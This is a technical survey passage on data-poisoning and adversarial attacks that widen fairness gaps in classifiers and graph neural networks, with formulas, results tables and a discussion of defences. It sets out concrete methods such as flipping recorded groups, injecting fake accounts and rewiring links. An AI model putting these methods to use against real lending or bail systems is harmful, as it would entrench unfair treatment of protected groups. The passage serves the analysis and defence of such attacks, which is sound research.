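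| Demographic parity | In training, δ = 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.159 | 76.8% | 79.1% |
| Demographic parity | After training, δ = 0 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 85.9% | 83.3% |

The poisoned data more than doubled the equalised odds gap under both methods, but it widened the demographic parity gap only when the developer enforced the constraint during training. Whether the attack transfers between fairness methods therefore depends on the fairness measure.

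One likely reason is that the measures compare groups of different sizes. Demographic parity ignores true labels, so the attacker has to distort the approval rate of a whole group. In the COMPAS data that Chang and colleagues prepared in much the same way, the smaller group had about 840 people, while the smallest combination of group and label had 152. An attacker with 211 records can outnumber only the people in that combination.

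A stricter constraint also wasn't always more fragile. When the sampling attack targeted only fairness, tightening δ from 0.12 to 0.05 raised the poisoned model's equalised odds gap from 0.126 to 0.185 but lowered its demographic parity gap from 0.195 to 0.099.

The two studies found opposite effects from attacks aimed only at accuracy. Van and colleagues saw the equalised odds gap of the δ = 0.1 target fall from 0.103 to 0.071, while Chang and colleagues saw it rise from 0.11 to 0.19. The targets were different types of model, and only Van and colleagues penalised their surrogate for unfairness, so either difference could be responsible. Van and colleagues also report that their attacks outperformed those of Chang and colleagues, but the method they describe is Algorithm 1, the weaker of Chang and colleagues' two algorithms on this dataset.

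### Changing the recorded group

An attacker who can edit existing records may not need to add new ones. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) calculates the smallest number of records an attacker must alter to make a fair learner produce a chosen model. It assumes the attacker knows the whole training procedure and can flip people's labels, their recorded group, or both. An obvious choice is the model the developer would have trained without the fairness constraint.

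Under an equal opportunity constraint, only people whose true label is favourable matter. Suppose the unconstrained model rejects p of them and approves q in the privileged group, and rejects r and approves s in the unprivileged group. The number of records to alter is

|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

For the lender's 200 applicants in the first table of the report, p = 14, q = 56, r = 15 and s = 35, which gives 350/91, or about 3.8. The attacker takes four people from the unprivileged group who would repay but whom the model rejects, and records them as privileged. Among people who would repay, the approval rates become 56/74 and 35/46, both about 76%, so the gap in the data falls from 0.10 to almost zero. The labels haven't changed, so the unconstrained model is still the most accurate. A developer seeking the most accurate model that satisfies a slightly relaxed constraint will now choose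 it, and the real gap will still be 0.10.

The formula is exact when the unconstrained model is the single most accurate one and doesn't use group membership as an input. For any other chosen model, the attacker first flips labels until that model is the most accurate, then flips groups. Jo and colleagues could only put upper and lower bounds on the number of changes this takes. As with added records, the attacker needs fewer changes when a group is small.

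The attacker needs only an unconstrained surrogate and the fairness measure to choose whose group to change. The choice does not depend on how the developer enforces the constraint. Jo and colleagues tested this on three fairness methods, using an artificial dataset of 6,000 points with two features. They trained the surrogate on the target's own data and changed the group in 3.2% of the training records. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between one group's approval rate and the overall rate, among people whose true label was favourable. The unconstrained model scored 0.19 on this measure.

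- **A limit on the covariance between group and distance from the decision boundary.** Unfairness rose from 0.05 to 0.14.
- **FR-Train, which uses a clean validation set to resist poisoning.** Unfairness rose from 0.03 to 0.08.
- **An error-tolerant method.** Unfairness rose from 0.06 to 0.19, the same as with no constraint at all. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, had designed this method to withstand tampering with the recorded groups.

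Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points under all three methods because the attack partly undid the constraint, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement. These results are evidence that the attack transfers across fairness methods, though only on artificial data. Choosing records carefully mattered less for the error-tolerant method, because changing groups at random also raised its unfairness, to 0.18. Random changes had almost no effect on the other two. The sampling attack by Chang and colleagues did not increase unfairness under any of the three.

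### Poisoning a fair representation

Some developers use methods such as gradient reversal to train a network to represent each person in a way that hides the protected attribute. Other models then use these representations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, attack such networks by changing some people's features but not their labels or recorded groups. They assume the attacker has full knowledge and control of the target model.

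The attacker tries to make the two groups' representations easy to tell apart, as measured by

s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average representations, and S₀ and S₁ describe the spread within each group. The score s is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread. The attacker works out how the network's parameters would need to change to raise s, then alters the poisoned records until training on them would push the parameters in nearly the same direction. The attacker again measures agreement by the cosine between two gradients, but here both gradients come from the target model. A penalty keeps the changes to the records small and limits them to a few features.

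Liu and colleagues report that the attack was highly effective against four representation methods, with as little as 5% of the training data poisoned. The attacker tailors the poisoned records to each target's gradients, so this doesn't show that records made for one method would work on another. If a representation reveals the group, models built on it are no longer guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity. Their decisions may still be equal across groups, but a gap is likely if group and label are closely related.

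### A guarantee that covers every attacker

The error-tolerant method has a proven limit on the damage that any attacker can do by altering at most a share η of the training records. In the main version, the attacker can change only the recorded protected attributes, but sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm, has unlimited computing power and can choose which records to alter. Celis and colleagues extend the result to attackers who also change labels and other features. Because the limit holds for attackers with complete knowledge of the target, it also holds for black-box attackers, however well their attacks transfer.

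The method measures fairness by a ratio between groups, such as the disparate impact ratio, and the developer wants this ratio to be at least τ. The benchmark for its result is the best fair classifier, which is the most accurate one that meets this requirement on the true data. The method also needs a number λ such that, in every group, the people this classifier approves make up at least a share λ of the whole population. For example, if the smaller group is 20% of the population and the classifier approves half of that group, λ can be 0.1.

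The learner then minimises error on the altered data under two conditions. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, they are:

ratio on the altered data ≥ τ · ((1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ))²

approved members of each group, as a share of all records ≥ λ − η

The first condition relaxes the required ratio so that tampering can't rule out the best fair classifier. The second excludes classifiers that approve very few people in some group, because an attacker could disguise how such a classifier treats that group by altering a few records.

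With enough data and η below λ/2, the resulting classifier's error rate is, with high probability, at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier. The reason is that altering a share η of the records changes any classifier's measured error by at most η. The chosen classifier can therefore look better than it is by η, and the best fair classifier can look worse by the same amount. The guaranteed ratio is about

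τ − 8ητ / (λ − 2η)

This part of the guarantee is useful only against attackers who control very little of the data. For τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed ratio is about 0.73 if the attacker alters 0.1% of the records, but zero if the attacker alters 1%. In general, it reaches zero when η is a tenth of λ.

The successful attack by Jo and colleagues therefore need not contradict the theorem. Half the people in their data had the favourable label, and that half was split between two groups, so λ was at most 0.25. The fairness guarantee therefore held only up to 2.5% altered data at most, and they altered 3.2%. On the COMPAS data used by Chang and colleagues, a guarantee for the rarer label would hold only up to about 0.7%, or 15 altered records, and their attacker added 211.

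The method also reduces accuracy. Celis and colleagues tested it on COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute and 3.5% of the recorded genders altered. An unconstrained classifier was 67% accurate and had a ratio of 0.80. The error-tolerant classifier raised the ratio to 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the attack, but was only 60% or 61% accurate. Neither attack was designed to be the worst possible. The developer must also know or estimate η and λ. The proof applies to the optimal solution, which the solver used in the experiments might not find.

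A better algorithm could improve the guarantee only slightly. Celis and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accuracy less than η below that of the best fair classifier, and that any method guaranteeing a much better ratio would have a far higher error rate. If λ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no method can guarantee both useful accuracy and useful fairness, however few records the attacker alters. A developer whose model approves very few people in some group would therefore have to prevent the tampering, for instance by checking the recorded groups and labels against their source.

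## Do fairness attacks transfer between graph models?

Fairness attacks can transfer between graph models, even to models trained with a fairness method. But the effect is often small, and random changes sometimes do almost as much harm. A graph consists of people and the links between them, such as friendships on a social network. A graph neural network makes a prediction about each person from that person's features and those of the people they are linked to. An attacker can therefore change the decision about someone by adding or removing links, without altering that person's features.

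The surrogates in this field are mostly graph convolutional networks (GCNs). Each layer averages a person's numbers with their neighbours' and then applies weights learned in training. Suppose a lender's one-layer model approves anyone whose average exceeds 0.45. An applicant with a value of 0.6 has two neighbours with values of 0.6 and 0.3, so the average is 0.5 and the model approves the applicant. If the attacker links the applicant to someone with a value of 0.1, the average falls to 0.4 and the model rejects them. The link also changes the average of the person at the other end, and a second layer would pass both changes on to the two people's neighbours.

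Early attacks on graph neural networks aimed to cause errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), for example, describes how to alter the training graph so that the trained model performs worse. Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker could instead make the model less fair by adding links between people who differ in both group and label.

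In the later studies, the attacker sees the graph, the features, the protected attributes and the training labels, but not the target model. In poisoning attacks, the target model trains on the altered graph and then makes predictions on the same graph, so the results combine the effects of altered training data and altered inputs.

### One surrogate for several fairness methods

*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* introduces G-FairAttack, which is meant to work without knowing the target's fairness method. The target might penalise the demographic parity gap, the mutual information between score and group (how much the score reveals about the group), or the Wasserstein distance (how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's). The attacker trains a linear two-layer GCN on the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the total variation:

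TV = ∫ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| dz, for scores z from 0 to 1

where p₀ and p₁ describe how the scores are spread in each group. The researchers prove that TV is at least as large as the gap and the Wasserstein distance, and, under an extra condition, the mutual information. Suppose half of each group scores 0.6, while the other half scores 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the demographic parity gap is zero. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05, and TV is 1.

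The researchers argue that a surrogate with a low TV will resemble a target trained under any of the three penalties. The example shows a weakness in this argument, because a target that penalised only the gap would have nothing left to correct, while the surrogate would keep changing. Transfer depends on the two models responding alike to a new link, and they can respond differently even if both have small gaps.

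To choose links, the attacker tries flipping each candidate, which adds the link if it is missing and removes it if it exists. The score for a flip is

Δgap − c · |Δloss|, with c = Σ(Δloss · Δgap) / Σ(Δloss)²

where the sums run over all candidates. Suppose three flips would widen the gap by 0.030, 0.025 and 0, and raise the loss by 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Then c is 0.12 and the scores are 0.006, 0.025 and −0.012. The attacker picks the second flip, which widens the gap almost as much as the first without affecting the loss. If c is negative, the formula rewards changes in the loss instead of penalising them, but the attack also stops once the surrogate's training loss has changed by more than a set amount. For poisoning, the attacker retrains the surrogate after every flip.

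The table shows the target's demographic parity gap before and after the attack, averaged over three runs. In Facebook and Pokec, a Slovak social network, the links are friendships, and the attacker could flip up to 5% of the links. In Credit, the links connect bank customers with similar spending and payment patterns, and the attacker could flip up to 1%. FairGNN, like gradient reversal, trains the network against a predictor of the protected attribute. EDITS changes the features and links before training to make the groups more alike.

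| Target | Facebook, evasion | Facebook, poisoning | Pokec, evasion | Pokec, poisoning | Credit, evasion | Credit, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no constraint | 0.053 → 0.081 | 0.063 → 0.150 | 0.071 → 0.051 | 0.084 → 0.062 | 0.133 → 0.136 | 0.106 → 0.109 |
| GCN, gap penalty | 0.031 → 0.068 | 0.046 → 0.157 | 0.024 → 0.060 | 0.016 → 0.078 | 0.006 → 0.030 | 0.015 → 0.023 |
| FairGNN | 0.020 → 0.032 | 0.027 → 0.106 | 0.014 → 0.026 | 0.008 → 0.039 | 0.027 → 0.028 | 0.048 → 0.059 |
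| EDITS | 0.003 → 0.056 | 0.014 → 0.062 | 0.019 → 0.043 | 0.033 → 0.049 | 0.075 → 0.076 | 0.072 → 0.081 |

The attack widened the gap of every constrained target, though some increases were tiny. On Pokec, it narrowed the unconstrained GCN's gap, which the researchers attribute to the surrogate's fairness term. The attack was also less well hidden on the target than on the surrogate. Poisoning on Facebook lowered the accuracy of FairGNN and of the GCN with a gap penalty by about 2.5 percentage points.

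### Does the surrogate need a fairness constraint?

The researchers also adapted the 2019 poisoning attack to widen the gap, using a surrogate with no fairness term. The attack raised the unconstrained GCN's gap from 0.063 to 0.333 on Facebook and from 0.084 to 0.449 on Pokec. For targets with a fairness constraint, the gap never rose by more than 0.053 on either dataset. A fairness constraint can remove most of the effect of an attack built on an unconstrained surrogate.

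G-FairAttack did more damage to the constrained targets in most of these tests, but it also searches for links differently. To isolate the effect of the surrogate's loss, the researchers kept the search the same and replaced TV with either the gap penalty or no fairness term. Under poisoning on Credit, FairGNN's gap rose from 0.067 to 0.079 with no fairness term and to 0.081 with TV. For EDITS, the gap rose from 0.064 to 0.105 with no fairness term and to 0.113 with TV. The differences between surrogates are smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.012 to 0.019. On both targets, the surrogate with no fairness term produced about 85% of the increase that TV did.

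The choice of loss mattered more in one evasion test on Facebook. FairGNN's gap rose from 0.062 to 0.086 with TV, but barely changed with either alternative. For EDITS, leaving out the fairness term worked as well as TV. So training the surrogate under a constraint sometimes helps, but the evidence doesn't show that an attacker usually needs to.

### Random changes and other network designs

In the evasion test on Facebook, random flips raised the gap of EDITS from 0.003 to 0.047, while G-FairAttack's flips raised it to 0.056. On Credit, the two sets of flips gave identical results. EDITS rewires the graph itself, so it may have replaced both sets with much the same links.

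The researchers also tested G-FairAttack on GraphSAGE, a design that treats a person's own features separately from the neighbours'. In the evasion tests on Facebook, chosen flips raised the unconstrained network's gap from 0.140 to 0.153, barely more than random flips, which raised it to 0.151. When the target had a gap penalty, random flips raised the gap more, from 0.041 to 0.064, compared with 0.055 for chosen flips. Under poisoning, chosen flips had a clear advantage on every GraphSAGE target except EDITS. These results are better evidence that poisoning transfers between designs than that evasion does.

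### Following the effect of a link through training

*Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents FATE, an attack that poisons a graph's links with the two-level optimisation used to poison tables of data.

1. Train a linear two-layer GCN on the current graph, using the ordinary loss.
2. Estimate how the surrogate's unfairness b would change if each link became slightly stronger, including the effect on training.
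3. Flip the links with the highest preference scores, then repeat.

If A is 1 where a link exists and 0 elsewhere, the preference score for each pair of people is (1 − 2A) · ∇_A b. Adding a missing link with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.3, and removing an existing link with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.2, so both changes look useful. The score is only an estimate, because the gradient describes a very small change and the attacker must add or remove a whole link.

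FATE is meant to preserve accuracy, but the attacker's objective has no term for it. Kang and colleagues assume that links that increase unfairness need not harm accuracy much, and in their tests accuracy usually stayed about the same.

The table shows the demographic parity gap before the attack and after FATE changed 25% of the links, averaged over five runs. Pokec-n and Pokec-z are samples from two provinces, and Bail links defendants with similar criminal records and demographics. The graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so it combines information differently from the surrogate.

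| Target | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.071 → 0.121 | 0.066 → 0.086 | 0.080 → 0.091 |
| FairGNN | 0.067 → 0.091 | 0.070 → 0.103 | 0.084 → 0.092 |
| Graph attention network | 0.040 → 0.085 | 0.086 → 0.115 | 0.075 → 0.088 |

FairGNN did not block the attack, but on two of the three datasets its gap was already wider than the unconstrained GCN's before the attack. The test therefore provides little evidence about targets whose constraint has worked. The results for the graph attention network are consistent with transfer on Pokec-z and Bail, but on Pokec-n the standard deviation after the attack was 0.070, larger than the increase in the gap.

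Adding random links was again a strong baseline. On Pokec-z, it widened the GCN's gap more than FATE did at budgets of 10%, 15% and 20% of the links. The earlier attack by Hussain and colleagues was less predictable but could do far more damage. On Pokec-n, it narrowed the GCN's gap from 0.071 to 0.033 with a 5% budget, then widened it to 0.233 with 25%. The added links may have pushed the difference between the groups steadily in one direction, first removing the original advantage and then creating a larger one for the other group.

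### Individual fairness

Kang and colleagues also attacked individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. They measured violations by

Bias = Σ S_ij · ‖Y_i − Y_j‖², summed over pairs of people

where S_ij is the similarity between two people and Y_i is the model's output for person i. FATE's effect was weaker here. With 25% of the links changed, the GCN's bias rose from 0.9 to 1.4 on Pokec-n, from 2.6 to 2.9 on Pokec-z and from 7.2 to 7.6 on Bail. On the graph attention network, the increases were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, none larger than the standard deviation.

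The attack had little effect on InFoRM-GNN, which penalises this bias in training. Its bias rose from 0.5 to 0.6 on both Pokec datasets and fell from 1.7 to 1.6 on Bail. It also started with much less bias than the GCN, unlike FairGNN in these experiments. But the attack did not change the similarities S, so the penalty may have given the target model reliable information that a developer with only the poisoned graph would lack.

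### Fake accounts

Changing links between real users usually requires access to their accounts or to the database. In *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead add fake accounts, numbering 1% of the users with known labels. On their version of Pokec-z, that is about 100 fake accounts among nearly 68,000 users.

In the NIFA attack, the attacker first finds users whose predictions are uncertain by running a network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary. The attacker then adds fake accounts, each linked only to these uncertain users in one group, so that information circulates more within groups and less between them. Finally, the attacker adjusts the fake accounts' features to widen the gap between groups on a GCN surrogate, retraining the surrogate between adjustments to avoid fitting the attack to one set of parameters.

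| Target | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.071 → 0.174 | 0.009 → 0.101 | 0.038 → 0.135 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.043 → 0.062 | 0.017 → 0.033 | 0.043 → 0.102 |
| FairGNN | 0.019 → 0.057 | 0.014 → 0.061 | 0.020 → 0.059 |
| FairVGNN | 0.038 → 0.110 | 0.019 → 0.035 | 0.019 → 0.080 |
| FairSIN | 0.017 → 0.095 | 0.004 → 0.118 | 0.002 → 0.109 |

The last three targets use fairness methods, and DBLP is a co-authorship network. These results are the strongest evidence of transfer to constrained graph models, because most of these targets started with small gaps and the surrogate had no fairness constraint. After the attack, FairVGNN and FairSIN were less fair on Pokec-z than the unattacked GCN. Network design also mattered, since the gap on Pokec-z grew less for GraphSAGE, which had no constraint, than for any constrained target.

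Luo and colleagues reran the earlier attacks on DBLP with a GCN target, changing as many links as their own attack did. The GCN's gap was 0.038 before the attacks, 0.068 after G-FairAttack and 0.036 after FATE. On the larger Pokec graphs, G-FairAttack did not finish within three days and FATE ran out of memory. FATE has to store a number for every pair of people, about 4.6 billion for Pokec-z.

### How fair were the targets?

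A model can have a small fairness gap and still predict poorly. In the Facebook experiments with G-FairAttack, some targets had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 78.66% in every run, which suggests that they predicted the same label for everyone. The GCN was only about two percentage points more accurate. The GraphSAGE targets are therefore a more informative test, since most were more than 90% accurate. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *FairGSE* that existing fairness methods for graph networks can do well on fairness measures while producing extremely high false positive rates.

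Fairness gaps also depend on training details. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that the rule for when to stop training was crucial to fairness results on synthetic graphs. In the G-FairAttack study, FairGNN's gap on the unaltered Facebook graph was 0.020 in the main evasion test and 0.062 in the test of surrogate losses. That difference is larger than many effects attributed to attacks, so averages over three or five runs can't establish small attack effects.

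### Defences that use the graph

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes two defences against attacks on links. One learns a corrected graph along with the model. The other gives less weight to links between dissimilar people, where attacks meant to cause errors concentrate. This second defence may miss attacks meant to reduce fairness. In the evasion test on Credit, 75% of the links that G-FairAttack changed joined people with the same label and the same group, and NIFA is designed to keep its links within groups.

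Luo and colleagues ignored the labels of the people whose predictions were most uncertain. This weakened their attack on Pokec-z, but the fairness gap remained clearly above its original value. They also suggest strengthening connections between groups and checking fairness before deployment. Such checks would undermine a basic assumption of these attacks, that the developer monitors only accuracy. Because fairness gaps vary between training runs, the developer would have to train the model several times to tell an attack from ordinary variation.

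### From social graphs to ordinary classifiers

The fairness methods in these experiments resemble those for ordinary classifiers, including penalties on the gap and adversaries that predict the group. The results are therefore good evidence that such methods do not guarantee protection from transferred attacks. They are weaker evidence about whether a constraint makes transfer easier or harder. The adapted 2019 attack mostly failed against constrained graph models. Chang and colleagues, however, found that on COMPAS, poisoned records chosen with an unconstrained surrogate did more damage to constrained targets.

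The effects are unlikely to be the same size in models that score each person separately, such as a lender's model for loan applications. Once such a model is trained, one person's record can't affect another's decision, so an evasion attacker has to alter every application whose decision they want to change. In a graph, changing one link can affect many people. Poisoning attacks are more comparable, but the graph experiments don't separate their effect on the model's parameters from the effect of the altered inputs.

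The attackers also had the target model's own graph, including the people the model would make decisions about. The G-FairAttack paper suggests that an outsider could collect data from a similar network and guess the missing labels, but it does not test this. Even with the data, an attacker may be unable to change the links. In the Credit and Bail datasets, a link means that two records are similar, so an attacker would have to alter the records or break into the system that computes the links.

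## Are fairness-constrained models easier to fool with transferred examples?

A fairness constraint can move a classifier's decision boundary closer to the data, which makes the classifier easier to fool. But it can also make the model's gradients less similar to those of an unconstrained surrogate, which weakens transferred attacks. The experiments that found greater vulnerability appear to have attacked the constrained models directly, so the case that these models are more vulnerable to transferred examples is mostly theoretical.

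### Equal error rates and the decision boundary

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies accuracy parity, which requires a model to have the same error rate in every group. It divides a model's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after some change within the budget ε. Inputs in this second group lie close to the decision boundary, so a constraint that moves the boundary can change the boundary error.

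The proof uses one feature and two groups of equal size. The feature follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1 in the narrow group, and mean μ₊ and standard deviation K in the wide group. Everyone in the narrow group is labeled negative, and everyone in the wide group is labeled positive. The classifier predicts positive for anyone whose feature value is above a threshold θ.

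Suppose the means are −1 and 1, and K = 5. The most accurate threshold between the means is where the two curves have the same height, at about 0.795. Nearly half of the wide group falls below it, so that group has a much higher error rate. For equal error rates, the threshold has to be the same number of standard deviations from both means:

θ − μ₋ = (μ₊ − θ)/K, so θ = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K + 1) = −1 + 2/6 ≈ −0.667

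The table compares the two thresholds for ε = 0.1.

| | Most accurate threshold | Fair threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error, narrow group | 3.6% | 37% |
| Natural error, wide group | 48% | 37% |
| Natural error, overall | 26% | 37% |
| Boundary error, narrow group | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Boundary error, wide group | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Boundary error, overall | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The fair threshold lies in the dense middle of the narrow group, so the boundary error almost triples. All of the increase is in the group that the original model served well.

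Tran and colleagues prove that the fair threshold has a boundary error at least as large as the most accurate threshold's, provided that ε and K are not too large. The example only just meets this condition, because K can be at most about 5.05 for these means and this budget. They also prove that a stronger fairness penalty moves the threshold steadily towards the fair one, which has the smallest average distance to the data of any threshold between the means. But average distance is a rough guide to vulnerability, and in the example it falls only from 2.91 to 2.53.

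In the proof, the classifier can use only one threshold. Since the wide group spreads in both directions, a more accurate rule would also predict positive for anyone below about −2.96. With two thresholds, equalising the error rates still raises the boundary error, from 1.4% to 2.5%, but by less than with one threshold.

### What the example implies for transfer

In the one-feature model, an attack crafted on the unconstrained model does as much damage to the fair model as a white-box attack would, although the theorem itself does not cover transfer. To cause errors, an attacker moves members of the narrow group to the right and members of the wide group to the left, wherever the threshold is, so the gradient alignment between any two such classifiers is 1. If the attacker moves every input by the full 0.1, the attack changes 2.3% of the fair model's decisions, compared with 0.8% for a target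 with the same threshold as the unconstrained model.

The attacker must submit all the altered inputs, including those that failed on the surrogate. The examples that fool the surrogate all start within 0.1 of 0.795, more than 1.3 away from the fair model's threshold, so none of them changes the fair model's decision, and submitting only these would give a transfer rate of zero. Gu and colleagues measure the share of examples fooling the surrogate that the target also misclassifies. That share would be about 52% here, because the fair model already misclassified those inputs before the attack.

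### When the constraint turns the gradient

With several features, a constraint can change the direction of the best attack as well as the position of the boundary. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best classifier for a given trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. Let p(x) be the probability that someone with features x has the favourable label, and q(x) the probability that this person belongs to the privileged group. The classifier approves the person if

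s(x) = p(x) − c − λ(q(x) − c̄) > 0

where c is the threshold without a fairness constraint, λ sets the strength of the constraint and c̄ is another constant. People whose features suggest that they are privileged therefore need a higher p(x) for approval. The gradient of the new score is

∇s = ∇p − λ∇q

The constraint changes the gradient's direction unless ∇p and ∇q lie along the same line. For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p(x) rather than being subtracted from it, but it can also change the gradient's direction.

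Suppose p rises by 0.3 per unit of an applicant's first feature and by 0.4 per unit of the second, while q rises by 0.6 per unit of the first feature and doesn't depend on the second. With λ = 0.5, the constrained score ignores the first feature, like the constrained target in the earlier linear example. With λ = 1, its gradient is (−0.3, 0.4), and its alignment with the unconstrained score is only 0.28. An attacker using an unconstrained surrogate would still raise the first feature, which now lowers the target's score.

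A transferred attack moves an input only about εR towards the target's boundary, where R is the alignment. For a small budget, the number of decisions it changes is roughly proportional to R times the density of people near the boundary. In the one-feature example, the fair threshold made this density about 2.75 times as high. If a constraint had the same effect on density in a model with several features, transferred attacks would change more decisions in the constrained target than in the unconstrained one only if R stayed above 1/2.75, or about 0.36. At R = 0.28 they would change fewer, even though a white-box attack would change almost three times as many. This assumes that the surrogate matches the unconstrained target perfectly. If it doesn't, its alignment with the constrained target must be more than 0.36 times its alignment with the unconstrained one.

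In the proof's model, group and label are the same, so equalising the error rates only changes how much each kind of error counts. The best possible classifier still ranks people by p(x), and the constraint moves only the threshold. Adding features to the model would therefore not necessarily change the gradient's direction. But in lending, both groups contain people who would repay and people who would not, so a constraint can change the ranking.

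### Group thresholds and constraints in training

If the model receives the protected attribute as an input, q(x) is always 0 or 1. Menon and Williamson show that the best classifier under demographic parity then applies a separate, constant threshold to p(x) in each group. The constraint therefore doesn't change the gradient's direction, so an unconstrained surrogate is as well aligned with the constrained target as with the original model.

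Group thresholds can still raise or lower the number of people near the boundary. Suppose a lender lowers the unprivileged group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. If that group's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.4, the new threshold is at the peak, and a small change to the inputs will reverse more decisions than before. If the curve is centred on 0.6, the threshold has moved away from the peak, and the same change will reverse fewer.

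Fairness constraints imposed during training can change the direction of a model's gradient, and so can some corrections made afterwards. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), a developer can reach the best fair classifier either way, and the threshold correction may differ from person to person. Whether the model can use the protected attribute when it makes a decision matters more than whether the correction happens during or after training. If it can't, the correction has to rely on the other features, which changes how the score responds to them.

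These results apply to ideal classifiers. A neural network trained under a fairness penalty may differ from an unconstrained one in many other ways, so a developer would need to measure the alignment directly.

### Tests on image classifiers

Tran and colleagues tested their theory on three kinds of neural network, including ResNet-50 and VGG-13, using CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and UTKFace (more than 20,000 photographs of faces). On UTKFace, the networks predicted either one of five ethnic categories or one of nine age brackets. The researchers warn that predicting such characteristics from faces is flawed and ethically troubling. They trained each network with a penalty on the differences between each group's average loss and the overall average, and averaged the results over ten runs.

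As the penalty grew, the differences between groups shrank and overall error rose. The networks' inputs also seemed to lie closer to the decision boundary. Exact distances are hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers instead measured the gap between its two highest class probabilities. This gap also shrinks when a network simply becomes less confident, so it is weaker evidence than an attack would be.

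The experiments attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and with a version of the fast gradient sign method that starts with a random step. The constrained networks had boundary errors up to 9% larger than the unconstrained ones. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it is far smaller than the near-tripling in the one-feature example. The paper describes no separate surrogate model, so the attacks appear to have been white-box and don't show whether examples crafted on an unconstrained network would transfer to a constrained one.

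A second way of enforcing fairness, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest losses, also increased boundary errors once the weighting was strong enough. *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, an earlier workshop paper, reported that making networks fairer across classes reduced their accuracy and robustness.

All these tests concern equal accuracy, and their groups seem to have been the classes that the network had to predict. Fairness measures used for loans or bail, such as equal opportunity and demographic parity, are different. In the two-group proof, nobody in the narrow group has a positive label, so the equal opportunity gap isn't defined. Closing the demographic parity gap would require the classifier to give positive predictions equally often to a group where everyone should get them and a group where no one should. The theorem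 therefore can't show that either constraint makes a model more vulnerable.

Researchers also disagree about which group becomes more fragile. In the one-feature example, the group with the lower original error rate does. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview of conflicts between safety goals, cites work in which fairness methods gave underrepresented groups more influence on the model but made those groups easier to attack.

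### Limiting the influence of extreme errors

Tran and colleagues propose replacing the usual training loss with the ramp loss:

ℓ = min(1, max(0, 1 − y · f(x)))

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's score, which is positive when the model predicts +1. Unlike the usual logistic loss, the ramp loss cannot exceed 1. For a wrong answer with y · f(x) = −5, the logistic loss is about 5.0 and the ramp loss is 1. For a correct answer with y · f(x) = 0.5, the logistic loss is about 0.47 and the ramp loss is 0.5. With the logistic loss, a few extreme errors can dominate a group's average, and a penalty on differences between group averages may then move the boundary a long way. The ramp loss limits the influence of these errors.

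In the vast majority of their tests, networks trained with the ramp loss were fairer and more robust than those trained with the usual loss. However, the ramp loss is flat for every misclassified input, so these inputs provide no gradient for training. Flat regions could also make a network hard to attack through its own gradients without making it robust. Testing with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary surrogate would help rule this out.

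### Are fairness and robustness compatible?

Later studies found that a model can be both fair and robust if it is trained for both. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, compared fairness methods applied before, during and after training, with and without adversarial training. The fairness methods alone did not make the models robust to attacks meant to widen gaps between groups. Adversarial training against attacks meant to cause errors did help, and combining it with a fairness method helped more. A network trained on the Adult dataset to resist attacks on fairness also became more robust to attacks meant to cause errors. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, a later version of this work, also conclude that each kind of robustness strengthens the other.

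The two kinds of attack partly overlap. Both try to lower the scores of unprivileged people who deserve approval, so training against one helps against the other. For privileged people who deserve approval, an error-directed attack lowers the score and a fairness-directed attack raises it. Chai and Wang connect these cases by assuming that the model's gradient changes slowly between similar people. They prove that an error-directed attack changes a privileged person's score by at most the change that a fairness-directed attack causes for a comparable unprivileged person, plus a term that is roughly

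√n · K · d · a

where n is the number of features, K limits how fast the gradient can change, d is the distance between the two people and a is the total size of the attack's steps. With 100 features, K = 1, d = 0.5 and a = 0.1, this term is 0.5. The score only ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is weak unless the two people are very similar or the model is very smooth.

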